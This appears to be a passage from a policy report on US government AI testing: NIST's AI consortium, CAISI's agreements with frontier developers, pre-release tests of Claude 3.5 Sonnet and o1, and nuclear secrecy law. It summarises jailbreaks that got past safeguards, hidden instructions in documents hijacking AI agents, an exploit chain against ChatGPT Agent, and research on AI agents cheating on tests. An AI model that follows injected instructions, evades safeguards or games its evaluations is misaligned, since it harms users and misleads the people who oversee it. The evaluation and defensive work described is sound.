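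The term placing inventions in the public domain departs from normal practice. In an ordinary CRADA, the laboratory can offer its partner an exclusive licence to an invention made by government staff, and the partner can usually own what its own staff invent. Those terms suit a company developing a new alloy but would suit a safety test badly, because a test becomes a common standard only if everybody can run it. However, the public-domain rule also gives a member with a valuable testing method a reason to keep it out of the joint work.

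Members are organisations, but the agreement must name everyone who works on the consortium's research. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, this includes people who help only informally or briefly, and those who never deal with NIST or another member. A university cannot add a graduate student until NIST has signed an amendment naming her. The rule makes clear who is bound by the agreement, which matters when rival companies share a working group. Because the consortium has hundreds of members, the rule presumably also leads to many amendments.

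NIST's power to end a dissenting member's agreement gives it much more control than the 30-day exit does. In an ordinary two-party agreement, either side can leave if it dislikes a change the other proposes, and the project usually ends. When a member leaves the consortium, the project continues under the new terms with the remaining members.

### Why the consortium does not test frontier models

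Clause 4.6 of the template keeps national security tests of specific models outside the consortium. Members can discuss how to test whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent, including which questions to ask, who should grade the answers and how to compare the model's help with that of a search engine. If NIST wants to use those questions to test a particular company's unreleased model, it does so under a separate agreement.

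There are good reasons for the split. The members include most of the leading American developers, and none of them would want competitors to see its model's failures before release. Some tests also involve classified information, or answers too dangerous to share with nearly 300 organisations. NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", which would be hard if that work included confidential tests.

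Consortium membership therefore gives no access to the models that worry people most. In a March 2026 briefing for its outside advisers, NIST (2026) listed its memoranda with frontier developers, which give its testers privileged access to models, separately from the consortium CRADA. It also named METR, RAND, Scale AI, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Illinois as partners under separate agreements. All five are also consortium members, so NIST evidently needed more than the consortium CRADA to work with them more closely.

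According to PolicyRisk, the May 2026 notice allows for separate research groups on national security. Eligible members could join at NIST's "sole discretion" and would have to meet extra security requirements that NIST would set later. These groups could bring some sensitive research closer to the consortium, but most members would remain outside them.

### What the working groups produced

The consortium worked in five areas during 2024: managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, evaluations, red-teaming, and the safety and security of models. None was dedicated to workforce skills or to how people understand AI, although both had been among the nine tasks.

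Members met in person for the first time in December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three pieces of work that they presented:

- **A voluntary reporting template.** Organisations could use it to share how they manage the risks listed in NIST's guidance on generative AI. The members presented findings on how such reporting might work.
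- **Chemical and biological misuse.** This group looked at how to judge what a model can do, how to describe the ways an attacker might use it, and how to design the evaluation.
- **Safeguards.** Members assessed the difficulties of stopping people from misusing models that companies offer as an online service.

The reporting template is the closest of these to a finished product. The other two were mostly accounts of what researchers still had to do. That is a reasonable result for ten months of part-time work by volunteers, and agreeing on what to measure can prevent a lot of wasted testing later. But NIST's summary includes neither test results nor the number of members who took part in each group.

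FedScoop, which covers technology in the federal government, was harsher. Its *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* said it was unclear what the consortium had been doing since 2024, because NIST had not published any records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly overstated, since the summary of the Maryland meeting covers a little of all three, but the complaint is fair for the period after that meeting.

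It is also hard to trace any NIST publication to the consortium. The March 2026 briefing covers recent guidelines on automated evaluations, statistical models and monitoring AI systems after release, as well as experiments on hijacking AI agents. It credits none of this work to the consortium, which it mentions only as a source of partners, an item in the White House's plans and a project that NIST was still redesigning. When NIST relaunched the consortium two months later, it described what the group had been set up to develop but named no guideline, benchmark or dataset that the group had completed.

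Members may still have influenced these documents. NIST staff could have heard a useful criticism in a working group and changed a draft without recording the source. Outsiders can't tell how often that happened, so they can't say what the consortium added to what NIST would have done anyway.

### The rewriting of the agreement

Trump took office six weeks after the Maryland meeting. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent members an amended agreement. It dropped AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness from the skills NIST expected of members, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". It also removed a passage about tools for authenticating content. In *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, Whitford (2025) reported for the news service MLex that by April the president's campaign against ideological bias in AI had begun to reach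 NIST's own scientists as well as their outside partners.

Recruitment had stopped too. NIST had expected to take applications again in 2025, but its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), last updated that June, still listed the consortium as closed to new members.

The White House then gave the consortium a new purpose in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. One of the plan's more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies was that NIST convene the consortium and establish new measurement methods to promote the development of AI. The recommendation appeared in a section on building an "evaluations ecosystem", according to *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals. The White House still wanted AI testing, but presented it mainly as a way to get reliable products into use.

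NIST took ten months to act on this. On 29 May 2026 it formally renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium, a name the White House had already used in the plan, and reopened it to applicants. NIST (2026) wrote in the Federal Register that existing members "may be asked" to sign amendments reflecting the new direction, but in its press announcement the same day it said they must sign.

One sentence about the consortium's purpose has survived each revision, with a different ending. NIST has always wanted to identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable" techniques and metrics, but what they are supposed to promote has changed:

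| Date | What the techniques should promote |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

By October 2026, NIST had reduced the areas of expertise it wants from members from 17 to 11. It removed AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods, and added security vulnerabilities. Interpretability, governance, psychometrics and the testing of AI systems remained.

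Some of these changes are only changes of label. A researcher who used to offer "AI safety" could probably offer "testing" and do the same experiments. The loss is more serious for research on people. A hospital that wanted to study when tired nurses stop checking a model's rankings would once have matched at least two areas on the list, human-AI teaming and socio-technical methods. No area on the list now specifically covers such a study, though the hospital could try to fit it under workforce skills or psychometrics, and PolicyRisk's summary includes healthcare among the consortium's focus areas.

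### The six task groups of 2026

NIST divided the relaunched consortium's work among six groups:

- **Testing standards.** Members help to write a "zero draft", an early but fairly complete text that NIST then gives to the private bodies that set technical standards. This one deals with how to check that an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
- **Annotation.** This group supports ARIA, a NIST programme that assesses the effects of AI systems in use.
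- **Evaluation methods.** Members identify the main gaps and open questions in the science of testing AI.
- **BENGAL.** Working with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, this group studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in large language models, so that intelligence analysts can use them with confidence.
- **Documentation cards.** These are standard forms for describing a dataset, a model, a system or a test.
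- **Chemical and biological security.** NIST is restarting the group from the original consortium.

Safety research continued after the renaming. The chemical and biological group deals with one of the most serious risks on AISI's original list, and BENGAL studies misinformation even though the AI Action Plan called for NIST to delete references to misinformation from its risk framework. BENGAL's purpose is narrow, however. It covers a language model misleading an intelligence analyst, but apparently not the same model misleading a voter or a patient.

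Most of the groups build on existing work. Before the relaunch, NIST had published outlines of zero drafts on testing and on documentation, and ARIA was already running. This should help the groups produce something quickly, but it will also make their contribution difficult to isolate. If a testing standard appears in 2027, a reader would need to compare NIST's earlier outline with the final text and know who proposed each change.

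In July 2026, NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume "in earnest" in August. By 20 October it had updated the member list and application form, so it was still administering the consortium, but neither page lists a meeting or a result from any of the six groups. It is unclear whether the research restarted on time.

People outside the consortium may not learn the details of its work soon, because NIST plans to give the complete list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, to members. In its invitation to applicants, NIST used to promise work that was "open and transparent". The October version omits those words but keeps the rest of the sentence.

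Members cannot easily fill the gap, because the amended agreement allows them to make only one public statement about the consortium, in wording supplied by NIST which stresses that it endorses no product. They may repost NIST's announcements, but to publish an opinion article they must send NIST the draft for review by its press office. These restrictions make sense for a company that might advertise its membership as a government endorsement, but much less sense for a civil-liberties group that wants to tell the public that a working group ignored its objections.

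NIST announced "more than 280" members in May, but the October list has 190 entries, including a few institutions that appear twice. NIST has not explained the difference. The list may include only organisations that have signed the new amendment, in which case the others may have refused, missed the email or been slow to sign. The gap alone does not show that members resigned en masse.

### Whether a consortium should be this broad

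The practical argument for wide membership is that NIST cannot observe most uses of AI from its own laboratories. A bank knows how a model fails when it processes loan applications, and a maker of farm machinery knows what happens when mud covers a camera. A consortium limited to AI developers would have plenty of models to test but would know much less about where they fail in use.

Broad membership may also make the results more acceptable. NIST's methods spread only if organisations choose to adopt them, and a company is more likely to adopt a test that its own engineers helped to write. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told NIST at the launch that industry, government and civil society had to work together to develop common standards. Meta had an obvious interest in helping to shape those standards, which is partly why its membership is useful, since a standard that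 the large developers ignore would achieve little. Because fair-housing advocates and universities are also members, everyone else has some reason to trust that the companies did not write the standards alone.

This argument depends on who does the work, and unpaid work favours rich members. In an invented example, each member lends the consortium one researcher for one day a week. A nonprofit with five researchers gives up 4% of its research time, while a company with 5,000 gives up 0.004%. The company can also send a specialist to every working group and have a lawyer read every draft. After a year, the member list would look as balanced as before, but the company's people might have written most of the text.

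If it had the money, NIST could support a nonprofit's research separately, with a grant or a cooperative agreement. A long list of members is weak evidence of broad influence, so NIST could also publish attendance and authorship for each group. This would cost almost nothing and would show whether the imbalance is real.

The consortium has been slow, but its large size probably explains little of the delay. Thirteen months passed between the first notice and the first meeting in person, and by the summer of 2026 NIST was still preparing to restart. The longest delay followed a change of president, when NIST rewrote the agreement, stopped recruiting and waited for a new mission. A consortium of ten members would have faced the same interruption. NIST can also avoid the usual delays of large committees, because members work in smaller groups and don't have to agree unanimously before it publishes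 something.

The members do not have to agree, because NIST decides almost everything. It admits members, chooses the topics, approves public statements and rewrites the contract, and it reserves the right to change the consortium's activities to suit current government priorities. The case for this arrangement is that if NIST let the members collectively recommend federal policy, it might have to charter them as an advisory committee. If it let them control the research, the largest companies could influence how their own products are tested. NIST also has more legitimacy to make these decisions than 280 unelected organisations voting among themselves, because it answers to Congress and the president.

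In 2025 it became clear that NIST could remove safety and trustworthiness from the consortium's agreement without the members' collective consent, although hundreds of organisations had joined a project with those aims. A member that objected could refuse to sign, but it would lose its place. A small nonprofit has little leverage when it threatens to leave, because the consortium can easily continue without it. A frontier developer has more, since NIST also wants access to its models.

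## Testing and research agreements between the Commerce Department and AI developers

Frontier developers give NIST access to their unreleased models under agreements separate from the consortium. AISI announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024, eight weeks before Biden signed NSM-25. AISI's successor, CAISI, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Under these agreements, government staff have tested models before their public release, often with safeguards reduced or removed.

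### Why the parties chose memoranda of understanding

The 2024 agreements are memoranda of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, they let the institute (AISI) receive each company's major new models before and after release. AISI and the companies would also jointly study how to measure models' capabilities and risks and how to reduce those risks. AISI planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute).

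*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the memoranda as not legally binding. If OpenAI had released a model without showing it to NIST first, the government would have had no contract to enforce.

An MOU probably suited both sides because neither was paying the other and NIST had no power to demand more. It also let them avoid the consortium's public-domain rule for inventions, which a developer would be very unlikely to accept for work on an unreleased model. But an MOU protects a developer's secrets less well, because it does not come with the CRADA statute's five-year protection for joint results.

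According to NIST's March 2026 briefing, the MOUs provide, among other things, privileged access to models before and after release. They also provide for confidential sharing of test results, so that the company can improve its safeguards and the center can improve its methods.

The third is a waiver of the company's terms of service. Developers generally forbid customers to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, and they may close the accounts of people who keep trying. A government tester who asks for the same forbidden instructions in 300 different ways looks just like an attacker, so without a waiver she might quickly lose her account.

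### Agreements with outside evaluators

CAISI used firmer contracts with the organisations that build tests. The briefing lists cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and data transfer agreements, which govern how one organisation may use another's data. The partners include METR, Scale AI, RAND, Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois, CSIS and SecureBio, a nonprofit that works to prevent engineered pandemics.

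Unlike the developers, which have models to offer, these partners mostly have questions and data. Under the agreements, CAISI could use private benchmarks and share versions that it had improved. Private questions are valuable because a model may have been trained on public ones and their answers, and would then score well from memory. CAISI also got company data to help it track how quickly people and businesses adopt AI, which is useful to economic policymakers but has little to do with safety.

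The owner of a private benchmark may not want to show the questions to the developer, and the developer may not want to hand over the model. On 27 March 2026 CAISI signed a CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes free software for computing on data held by several organisations. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as rigorous testing even when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential.

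Suppose a hospital has 2,000 patient records that would be excellent for testing a medical model. Privacy law may stop it from sending the records to the developer, who won't share the model with the hospital. With suitable software, they could run the test so that each side sees only the final score. If CAISI and OpenMined can make this work reliably, other evaluators could use the method. NIST's announcement describes planned research and includes no results.

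### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

AISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published detailed reports on both. Both models are long out of date, but the reports show how the testers worked and how much they could learn in a short time.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain their procedure in the Claude report. Staff first ran the model on practice tasks and read the results by hand, looking for failures caused by their own set-up. For example, a model might fail a hacking task because a program in the test environment had crashed. They fixed such problems, ran the full set of tests, and shared their initial findings with Anthropic before it released the model on 22 October 2024.

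For many tasks, the testers turned the model into an agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal. The model received a task description and proposed a command. The testers' software ran the command in an isolated computer environment and returned the result to the model, which then proposed its next step. This continued until the model solved the task or reached a limit.

The table gives the main scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and from the hacking tests in the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024).

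| Model | Test | Score | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hacking tasks at apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Improving other AI models (US) | 57% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% |
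| o1 | 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 45% | 35% |
| o1 | Hacking tasks at non-expert level (UK) | 79% | 90% |

An "apprentice" here has one to three years of professional cybersecurity experience. In the test of improving other AI models, 0% means no improvement and 100% means as much improvement as the best human effort achieved.

Small gaps in the table mean very little. Claude's 32.5% is 13 challenges out of 40, and the best comparison model solved 14. The released version of the same Claude model also solved 14 when AISI ran it a month later as a comparison for o1. o1 had a larger lead. It solved 18 challenges, including every one that any comparison model solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. But the standard error was about 8 percentage points, so a different set of 40 challenges could have produced a noticeably different gap. The o1 report also gives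 two figures for o1's score on the UK's apprentice-level tasks, 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results.

The biology results show that testing a model without software tools can understate its abilities. AISI gave Claude multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, and Claude scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables. When AISI also gave it bioinformatics software, Claude beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings.

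AISI tested Claude's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked. UK AISI also used some of its own and found that it could routinely get past the version of the safeguards it tested. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses. NIST's summary does not mention any change that Anthropic made because of the test. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presents the testing as part of the company's work with outside experts.

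The institutes warned readers not to treat either report as a judgement on whether the model was safe to release. They had only a short time with each model and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so an attacker with more time and money might have got more out of the same model. The o1 they tested was an early version that had trouble using software tools, and they had to build workarounds.

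OpenAI released o1 about six weeks after Biden signed NSM-25, but Anthropic had released the upgraded Claude two days before the signing, so AISI was already doing much of what section 3.3(e) called for. Section 3.3(e) also lists chemical weapons, but neither report has a section on them.

### From access to a fix

In 2025 the center moved from measuring what models could do towards looking for flaws in finished products. The clearest example is its work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes that work from start to finish.

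OpenAI gave CAISI early access to its AI agent, which helped the team understand how the system was built. The team later attacked the released version and found two previously unknown security flaws. The testers initially thought that other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but then found a way to combine the flaws with a weakness in the AI itself. The resulting attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

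CAISI immediately reported the two software flaws to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day. CAISI had experts in both conventional security and AI, whereas a conventional security team alone might have dismissed the flaws and an AI team alone might never have looked for them.

CAISI achieved this success by attacking a product that people were already using, so it was not strictly a pre-deployment test. Early access helped, but the testers needed more time than they had before the launch. OpenAI concluded that continuing work can be more valuable than a single test before release.

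Anthropic gave the US and UK governments unusually deep access to its "constitutional classifiers", which detect and block attempts to misuse its models. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers received early versions of the classifiers, models with and without protection, internal documents about known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores for each message. The scores showed testers how close a failed attack had come to succeeding.

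The testers found several kinds of weakness, some before release and some after. Anthropic fixed individual faults, and one finding led it to restructure its safeguards to address a whole class of attacks. This is probably the most far-reaching change either company has attributed to the testing. But Anthropic did not report success rates or repair times, or separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's.

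OpenAI described the two bodies' work separately, crediting CAISI with finding the flaws in ChatGPT Agent and UK AISI with testing the safeguards against biological misuse in that product and in GPT-5. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports and met OpenAI's staff roughly once a week from May to August 2025. OpenAI made a range of fixes in response, and by the end UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger.

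NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for details, and UK AISI did the same. The public evidence for these improvements therefore comes mainly from the companies that made them. OpenAI's account is still fairly convincing because the company admits to a serious flaw in a product it was selling. But neither company had much reason to write about problems it had decided not to fix.

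### More than 40 evaluations

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. Developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers could measure capabilities that safeguards might otherwise hide. The agreements allow tests in classified environments.

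A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated MOUs, which CAISI had renegotiated to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The 2024 announcement had promised research on "safety risks", whereas the new announcement emphasised national security, voluntary product improvements and international competition in AI.

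The total of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because NIST counted tests of released and unreleased models together and did not break the figure down by company or subject. An evaluation could be a month of attacks on a new product or an automated run through a standard set of questions.

The center has been much more open about Chinese models. CAISI published an assessment of the capabilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Anyone could download the model, so CAISI did not need the company's permission. An earlier evaluation found that models from China's DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In NIST's announcement of that result, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates".

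The public can learn more from the center about the faults of Chinese models than about those of the American models that most Americans use. This is partly because the AI Action Plan asked for evaluations of Chinese models. It is also because American developers share their models under the agreements on the understanding that the results stay confidential, while a company that puts its model on the internet gets no such promise.

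### Bringing in other agencies' experts

NIST employs experts in measurement and computing, but it does not design nuclear weapons or track foreign hackers. On 20 November 2024, AISI set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce to bring in people from agencies that do. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* linked the taskforce directly to NSM-25, which Biden had signed four weeks earlier.

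The taskforce's first members came from the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it included people from more than ten agencies. Members were to develop tests together, assess risks, and hold joint exercises in which they attacked AI models. The work was to cover subjects ranging from nuclear and biological weapons to critical infrastructure.

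With TRAINS, a developer deals with the center instead of negotiating separately with each agency. The center can bring in a biologist from one department and a codebreaker from another. The advisory committee rules do not apply to TRAINS because it consists of federal agencies.

In the o1 test, specialists from the NSA and the cybersecurity agency joined AISI staff in reading transcripts of the model's hacking attempts and judging how hard and realistic the challenges were. Automated scoring cannot make these judgments, which matter because a model that solves a puzzle from a student competition may still be unable to break into a bank's network.

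NIST has published less about what TRAINS itself has found. TRAINS aims in part to send findings to other national security agencies, and much of the subject matter is secret. The center's mandate now covers leading "unclassified evaluations", according to its NIST web page, so other agencies presumably lead when a test requires secret information.

### Research or a service

Testing a model does not always speed up progress in AI safety, which was a goal of NSM-25. When CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI fixed them, the product's users became safer. Other developers learned from the work only because OpenAI chose to publish an account of it. Otherwise, CAISI would have given one of the world's most valuable startups a free security inspection without teaching other developers anything.

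A briefing to officials about an unreleased model is also a service to government. It may help them prepare for new kinds of cyberattack, but researchers elsewhere cannot build on it. The guidelines and tools that NIST expected from CAISI's MOU with the General Services Administration are likewise a service to government.

The center has also produced knowledge that others can use:

- **Hijacked agents.** Staff built an imitation of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files, to study how hidden instructions in a document or email can take over an AI agent. They published early results in January 2025 and released their improved test code.
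- **Tests that overstate security.** CAISI built a system that searches automatically for better attacks. NIST's briefing reports that standard benchmarks often make models look more secure than they are against an attacker who adapts.
- **Cheating.** Staff published research on how AI agents cheat in tests to get higher scores, which matters to anyone who relies on those scores.
- **Statistics and monitoring.** One report, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to analyse their results. Another, NIST AI 800-4, draws on workshops and published research to describe the difficulties of monitoring AI systems after release.

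Little of this work obviously needed an agreement with a developer. Researchers can study hijacking or cheating with models that anyone can buy, and the report on monitoring relied on workshops and earlier papers. The main exception is the two joint evaluations, in which AISI and UK AISI tested models before release and published their methods and scores. Private access may have influenced the other research in ways that NIST has not described. Based on the public record, though, the agreements have done more to fix particular products than to advance the science.

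In their 2025 posts, both companies reported learning from the partnerships that outside testers discover more when they can see how the safeguards work, try parts of them separately and keep working with the developer's engineers. Governments and companies that arrange tests elsewhere can use the same approach.

### Ten million dollars and two lost directors

The center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put its funding for the year at about $15 million, counting half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

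Transformer estimated that UK AISI had almost six times as much money as its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, put the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The comparisons are consistent if Transformer used the $15 million figure, since both then imply a British budget of $80–90 million.

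Michael Kratsios, the White House's top science official, told Congress in July 2026 that the center could use more money. The people it needs can easily earn more at a private company, so he wanted it to attract experts for temporary "tours of duty". These would bring in people who know how frontier models work, but many would come from the companies the center tests and might expect to return to them.

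In April 2026 the center's new director, Collin Burns, lost his job after four days. According to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House removed him after realising he had been a researcher at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. He had a conflict of interest under the usual one-year ethics bar, but someone else could have handled Anthropic's agreement.

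Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced him and left in July after three months. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had been temporary from the beginning, according to Bennet (2026) in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and in early November the center still had no permanent director.

Transformer found signs that the center had lost influence. Fall's office seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model shortly before the Commerce Department blocked it in June 2026, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision. Recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This comparison may slightly understate CAISI's work, because a company can fix a problem CAISI found without saying so publicly, but both companies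 readily credited CAISI in 2025.

### Bills to give the center a legal footing

NIST has statutory power to test AI, but the executive branch created the center, so Lutnick could rename it and change its mission without asking Congress. In January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, called it unhealthy for each administration to create a new agency for the same job. Kratsios supported putting the center into law but wanted it to concentrate on standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

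The House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, on 25 June 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would make the center permanent and authorise funding for it. The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the center needed closer to $100 million and proposed that figure in an amendment, but he withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. Transformer instead attributes the lower figure to House rules, which it says did not allow the committee to go above $20 million.

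What appears to be the same bill, which Transformer calls the AI Security and Innovation Act, would also order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST and give it more powers. A longer draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan would have the center license private auditors of AI models. Frontier companies would have to hire one but could ignore its recommendations.

Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* reports that the bill would make the center permanent, create testbeds at the national laboratories and make it easier to hire technical experts. A Senate committee had approved an earlier version in 2024.

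None of these proposals had become law by late July. The annual defence bill is another possible route, since Congress used one to pass the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the fiscal 2027 bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

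A statute like H.R. 9363 would make the center harder to abolish and might make it easier to recruit staff. It would not require developers to provide their models for testing, so even with much more funding, the center would still depend on their voluntary cooperation.

### Can a tester be independent if the company controls access?

The main objection to the agreements is that the developer decides which model to share, when, and for how long. It can offer a test a few days before launch, when a serious finding would be hard to act on. It can also stop sharing. In September 2026 Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos 5.1 model out of UK AISI's pre-release testing and planned to provide it later, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI had by then worked with the company for about two years.

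The public is unlikely to find out if officials soften a report to keep a company's goodwill, because the results are confidential and the administration stopped even the center's own assessment reports in June 2026. The center's staff have since begun reporting informally to the White House, which puts them under political as well as commercial pressure.

No American law would have given the government access to o1 before its release, so without the agreements AISI would have had to wait until the model went on sale. The companies also gave testers unprotected models, unfinished safeguards and classifier scores, which a law might easily have left out. A company forced to cooperate would probably provide only what its lawyers decided the law required, and its engineers would not talk with testers every day.

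This is a good argument for the kind of work CAISI did on ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI shared the government's interest in finding the flaw because it did not want criminals taking over its customers' accounts, and it could fix the flaw in a day. Their interests diverge when the remedy is to delay a profitable model for six months or not release it at all. No published account from NIST, OpenAI or Anthropic describes a test that led to either outcome. Perhaps no model has been dangerous enough to justify one, but under a voluntary agreement CAISI could not require a developer to delay or withhold a model that was.

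## The Energy Department: nuclear risk testing and the Genesis Mission

In NSM-25, Biden made AISI the main tester of frontier models but assigned testing for nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. The department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's warheads and works to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists and other states.

NNSA has the knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are correct. Suppose a user asks a model for one measurement in a bomb design, and the model gives a figure without any caveat. A wrong figure might set a bomb maker back, but a correct one is a serious problem for the model's developer, whose staff can't tell whether the figure is correct. A weapons physicist at a national laboratory might know at once, but she could reveal a secret just by confirming the figure.

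### Information that is secret from the start

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created a category of information called Restricted Data. It covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and the use of those materials to produce energy, except information the government has declassified.

Restricted Data is "born secret", as Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, a Princeton University blog post. It is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private company or a student with no access to government files, whereas most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Anyone who communicates or receives Restricted Data commits a crime if they intend to injure the United States or have reason to believe that someone will use the information to do so. The attorney general can also ask a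 court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton physics student, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified his work. Three years later, the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how to build a hydrogen bomb. Morland had interviewed scientists and gathered public material. The Energy Department sued, arguing that the article was dangerous because it explained certain concepts together for the first time, and a judge temporarily blocked it.

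Language models are good at combining scattered facts, so a model could produce Restricted Data without having seen a secret document. This creates a legal risk for a company that tests its own model. If a tester gets the model to describe a working weapon, the answer may already be classified when it appears on her screen. She might break the law by pasting it into a report for her colleagues, and she may not know enough physics to realise it.

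Her guilt would depend on what she intended or had reason to believe. Zhang and Henderson argue that a developer that has publicly warned about nuclear misuse would find it hard to deny that it saw the danger. If so, the companies most candid about the risk have the most legal exposure, which gives them a reason not to warn about it.

The law may also treat open and closed models differently. If anyone can download a model and extract a weapon design from it, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) might be Restricted Data. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be Restricted Data. A good filter could therefore protect the company legally as well as make the model safer.

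Zhang and Henderson add that the energy secretary or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could subpoena a developer if they suspected that its model reveals nuclear secrets. Officials with grounds for suspicion could therefore compel a developer to cooperate, which CAISI cannot do in its voluntary tests.

They also think there is a high chance that courts would hold a developer liable for its model's answers, which seems too confident. The *Progressive* ruling was a preliminary order from one trial judge and does not bind other courts. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information, so no appeals court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

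### The tests Biden ordered

Section 3.3(f)(iii) of NSM-25 set the department three dated tasks:

| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 21 February 2025 | Seek to develop a way to test models rapidly and systematically for nuclear and radiological risks |
| 22 April 2025 | Complete the first evaluations of a frontier model, within 30 days of NNSA receiving it |
| 21 July 2025, then every year | Report the findings to the president, recommend any fixes, and say whether the testing methods are adequate |

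Radiological risks include "dirty bombs", which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The White House wanted NNSA to have facilities for classified and unclassified tests, automated tests that staff would update regularly, and an interface for people to attack a model by hand. NNSA was to test models as they were and, where appropriate, after extra training that might make them more capable. A model that can provide little information about weapons when released may provide more after an attacker trains it on a few hundred technical papers.

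NNSA also had to work out the technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' models into these facilities. It cannot share Restricted Data with a company whose staff lack clearance, so the company has to send its model instead, even though the model is a trade secret.

It is unclear whether the department met the deadlines. The memorandum required the results to go to the president and, within 30 days of each evaluation, to AISI, but it did not require the department to publish them. The department also depended on companies to supply models, although one company had already done so.

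### Claude in a top-secret environment

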